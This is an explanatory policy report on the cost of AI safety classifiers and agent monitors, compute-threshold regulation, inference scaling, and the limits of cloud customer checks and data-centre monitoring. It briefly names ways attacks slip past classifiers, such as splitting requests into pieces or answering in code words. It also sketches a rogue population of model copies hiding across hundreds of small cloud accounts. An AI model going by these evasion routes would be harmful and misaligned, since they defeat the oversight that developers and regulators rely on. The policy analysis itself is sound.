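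The classifiers' successor uses the same idea. Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report a 40-fold reduction in cost, but they measure it from a stronger and more expensive classifier that they built for comparison. A table published by the vendor OwnYourAI gives the costs relative to the earlier generation:

| System | Cost relative to the earlier generation |
|---|---|
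| Earlier generation | 100% |
| New classifier that checks the request and answer together | 150% |
| Two-stage version, which sends only suspicious cases to the costlier stage | 27.8% |
| Final version | 3.5% |

If the earlier generation added 23.7%, the final version adds about 0.8%, close to the roughly 1% that the security company NeuralTrust gives. The final version also appears to be safer. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that made the model answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. NeuralTrust says some attacks still get through, for example by splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces or having the model answer in code words.

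Monitoring agents seems to cost more than monitoring chats. OpenAI put the overhead of its August system at roughly 20% of the inference it covers, though this varies widely between jobs. At that rate, monitoring a cluster of 100,000 H100s would take the computing power of another 20,000, which would cost about $350 million a year to rent at $2 an hour each. Agents are probably harder to check because a monitor has to follow a long series of actions, each of which may look harmless. OpenAI's monitors also look for anything from data theft to attempts to disable safeguards, rather than for a known list of dangerous subjects as Anthropic's classifiers do.

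OpenAI said it wouldn't bill customers for this monitoring (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). A company with OpenAI's margins can afford this expense more easily than a host that sells an open-weight model close to cost.

Only whoever runs the model can use the cheapest methods. A probe needs access to the activations, so an auditor or customer who receives only text has to pay for a separate model to read it. Inspectors could run probes on the operator's systems, but they would then depend on the operator to show them everything.

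### Laws that count training computation

Governments have mostly chosen which models to supervise by how much computation went into training them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and requires developers to publish safety information, with fuller requirements for developers that also meet a revenue test. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules for these models from August. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump rescinded it.

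On H100s running at 30% of their peak, 10^25 FLOP takes about 9 million chip-hours and costs about $19 million at $2 an hour. Reaching California's threshold costs ten times as much. Few developers can spend this much on one model, so the laws don't cover most of the industry.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, has 104 billion active parameters, so it would pass the EU's threshold after about 16 trillion tokens of training and California's after about 160 trillion. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so K3.1 Pro is probably above the EU's threshold but may be below California's, even though it was only about three months behind the best public models.

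Inference scaling is a more basic problem because neither threshold counts the computation customers use after release. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, might match one above both thresholds if it used 10,000 times the usual inference.

The price of doing this depends on how many answers someone needs. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer with 10,000 times the inference costs $100. A thousand such answers cost $100,000, which a criminal group could afford. A million cost $100 million, which is more than the cost of training a model up to the EU's threshold. Thresholds are therefore more likely to miss someone who needs a few excellent answers than someone who offers such answers to the public.

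Ord thinks thresholds still have some use despite the problem, because extra inference helps only up to a point and raising that limit takes substantial research. Models with more training also benefit from longer reasoning, so the most capable systems will probably still be those that use the most computation in both training and inference. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much inference as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model, but OpenAI was a leading company that regulators already knew about.

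A threshold is also cheap to apply. A developer can estimate a model's training computation before training begins, and a regulator can compare the estimate with the company's hardware. Testing the finished model is more informative but gets expensive if inspectors have to test it with large inference budgets. The o3 preview's more expensive run on 100 ARC puzzles cost about $456,000, and a serious safety assessment would need to include many more kinds of task.

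### What could supplement the thresholds

Ord's simplest proposal is to keep the thresholds but require developers to test models with as much inference as users might give them. Under the AI Act's code of practice, developers are already supposed to take inference into account. Such testing improves the assessment of models that the law covers, but not of those below the threshold.

To cover those models, lawmakers could add a lower threshold of, say, 10^24 FLOP for models that have had further training to reason at length. But almost every new model now has some such training, so the rule could apply to many more developers than lawmakers intended. Someone could also add this training to another company's model after its release. Ord warns that the extra complexity would blur the clear boundary that makes thresholds useful.

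Regulators could instead decide which models to supervise by testing what they can do, though they would have to know a model exists before they could test it. The AI Act lets the EU's AI Office designate a model as a systemic risk based on its abilities. Ord says California couldn't switch to such tests under SB 53. Tests would also catch small models distilled from larger ones. The 622 chip-hours needed to distil an 8-billion-parameter model amount to less than 10^21 FLOP on an H100 at 30% of its peak, about 1/15,000 of the EU's threshold.

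Another approach is to regulate companies that develop the most advanced AI, whatever the size of their models. Ord thinks inference scaling strengthens the case for this, especially if companies use large amounts of inference to improve models they haven't released. Regulators could then examine internal systems before any product is released. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* suggests they could, for example, ask for structured evidence about a model's risks before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. These rules would suit the few companies that run costly agents in their own data centres. They would do much less about a small group that downloads a model and pays for a lot of inference.

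### Cloud customers and large data centres

Cloud companies could notice some of those groups if they checked who rents their chips. Banks already make similar "know your customer" checks to prevent money laundering. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

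A check designed for training runs will miss most people who only want to run a model. Training up to the EU's threshold in 39 days takes 10,000 H100s. Running Kimi K3.1 Pro takes 24, which cost about $8,000 to rent for a week, and many ordinary business orders are that size. Cloud companies could check every customer who places such an order, but the expense would be harder to justify. If a careful check cost $500, it would add 6% to the $8,000 order and almost nothing to the $19 million order for the training run.

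The cloud company might not learn much from such a check. A host that sells tokens can read the requests, but a company that rents out whole machines normally can't see what its customers run on them. It could confirm a customer's identity without knowing that the customer had removed a model's safeguards. A false identity or a series of small accounts could defeat the identity check too. The rogue population that METR imagined, with $200 million a year to spend, could rent about 11,000 H100s. If it rented them in groups of 24, it would look like more than 450 small customers at different cloud companies.

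Governments can detect large clusters of chips more easily than small ones. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 110 megawatts, so its owner needs a major grid connection, cooling equipment and usually planning permission. A cluster of 24 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building can supply. Training works best with all the chips in one place, but copies of a finished model can run on separate machines in different cities. Ord therefore expects data centre monitoring, customer checks and chip export controls to become less effective as more AI progress comes from inference.

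A million copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro would draw between 330 megawatts and 2 gigawatts in total, even if the operator spread them across thousands of sites. Chipmakers would still have records of the first sales of the chips, and few buyers could afford so many. Governments are therefore much more likely to notice hardware for millions of copies than for a few dozen.

From outside, a data centre that serves millions of unrelated customers looks the same as one where a million copies of a model work on a single project. Its power use limits how many copies it could run but doesn't reveal their instructions. To learn whether the copies are cooperating, a government would need access to the operator's logs and enough monitoring to find the important messages in them.
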